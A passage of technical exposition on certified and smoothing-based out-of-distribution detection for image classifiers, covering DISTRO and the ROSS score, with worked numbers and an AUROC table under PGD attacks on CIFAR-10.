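With σ = 0.25, a change of length 0.1 raises the averaged confidence by at most 0.32, so an outlier that starts at 0.4 cannot exceed 0.72. For larger changes, the bound soon becomes useless. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 0.01, as ProoD's guarantee allows, is a change of length 0.55. The bound then permits an increase of 1.77, which is no restriction because confidence cannot exceed 1.

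The guarantee covers only the averaged classifier. In practice, the average has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability and computing it takes many passes through the network. Franco and colleagues' full method, DISTRO, uses a diffusion model to remove noise before classification and adds a certified discriminator like ProoD's. They report that it improves on earlier approaches by about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100, averaged across all their detection measures.

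A cheaper variant gives up the guarantee. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, compute an existing score on 25 noisy copies of the input and take the median, S. They also measure how much the 25 scores vary, using the median absolute deviation, M. Their score, ROSS, is S itself if S is below a threshold t, set at the 5th percentile for in-distribution inputs. Above the threshold, it is

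t + (S − t)(1 + 0.05/M)

If t = 0.5 and S = 0.9, an input scores 2.9 when M = 0.01 and 1.1 when M = 0.1. The method assumes that scores vary more around outliers. It needs the threshold t because some obvious outliers have low but very stable scores and should get no bonus.

The table shows AUROC in percent on CIFAR-10 when PGD lowers the scores of in-distribution images or raises the scores of outliers. PRO, an earlier method, shifts each input to lower its score before testing whether it is an outlier.

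| Score | ε = 2/255, in-distribution lowered | ε = 2/255, outliers raised | ε = 8/255, in-distribution lowered | ε = 8/255, outliers raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 68.4 | 57.8 | 27.9 | 3.8 |
| Energy score | 72.3 | 55.2 | 20.8 | 3.2 |
| fDBD | 76.2 | 69.5 | 35.5 | 17.9 |
| PRO with fDBD | 82.7 | 74.9 | 54.1 | 19.6 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 81.0 | 81.0 | 59.1 | 58.8 |

PRO helps much more against attacks that lower scores than against those that raise them, while ROSS does about equally well against both. ROSS somewhat reduces performance on unaltered images. Applied to GEN, it had a mean AUROC of 84.7%, compared with 90.3% for GEN alone in the Vendi paper's comparison on the same outlier sets.

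The attack in these tests follows the gradient of the underlying score, so it is not designed to beat ROSS. An attacker who knows about the defence can get around its random noise by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies to find a usable direction. Stoica and colleagues describe ROSS as a first line of defence and accept that stronger attacks may call for adversarial training. Even under the table's attack on outliers, ROSS with fDBD had an FPR95 of 82% at ε = 8/255.
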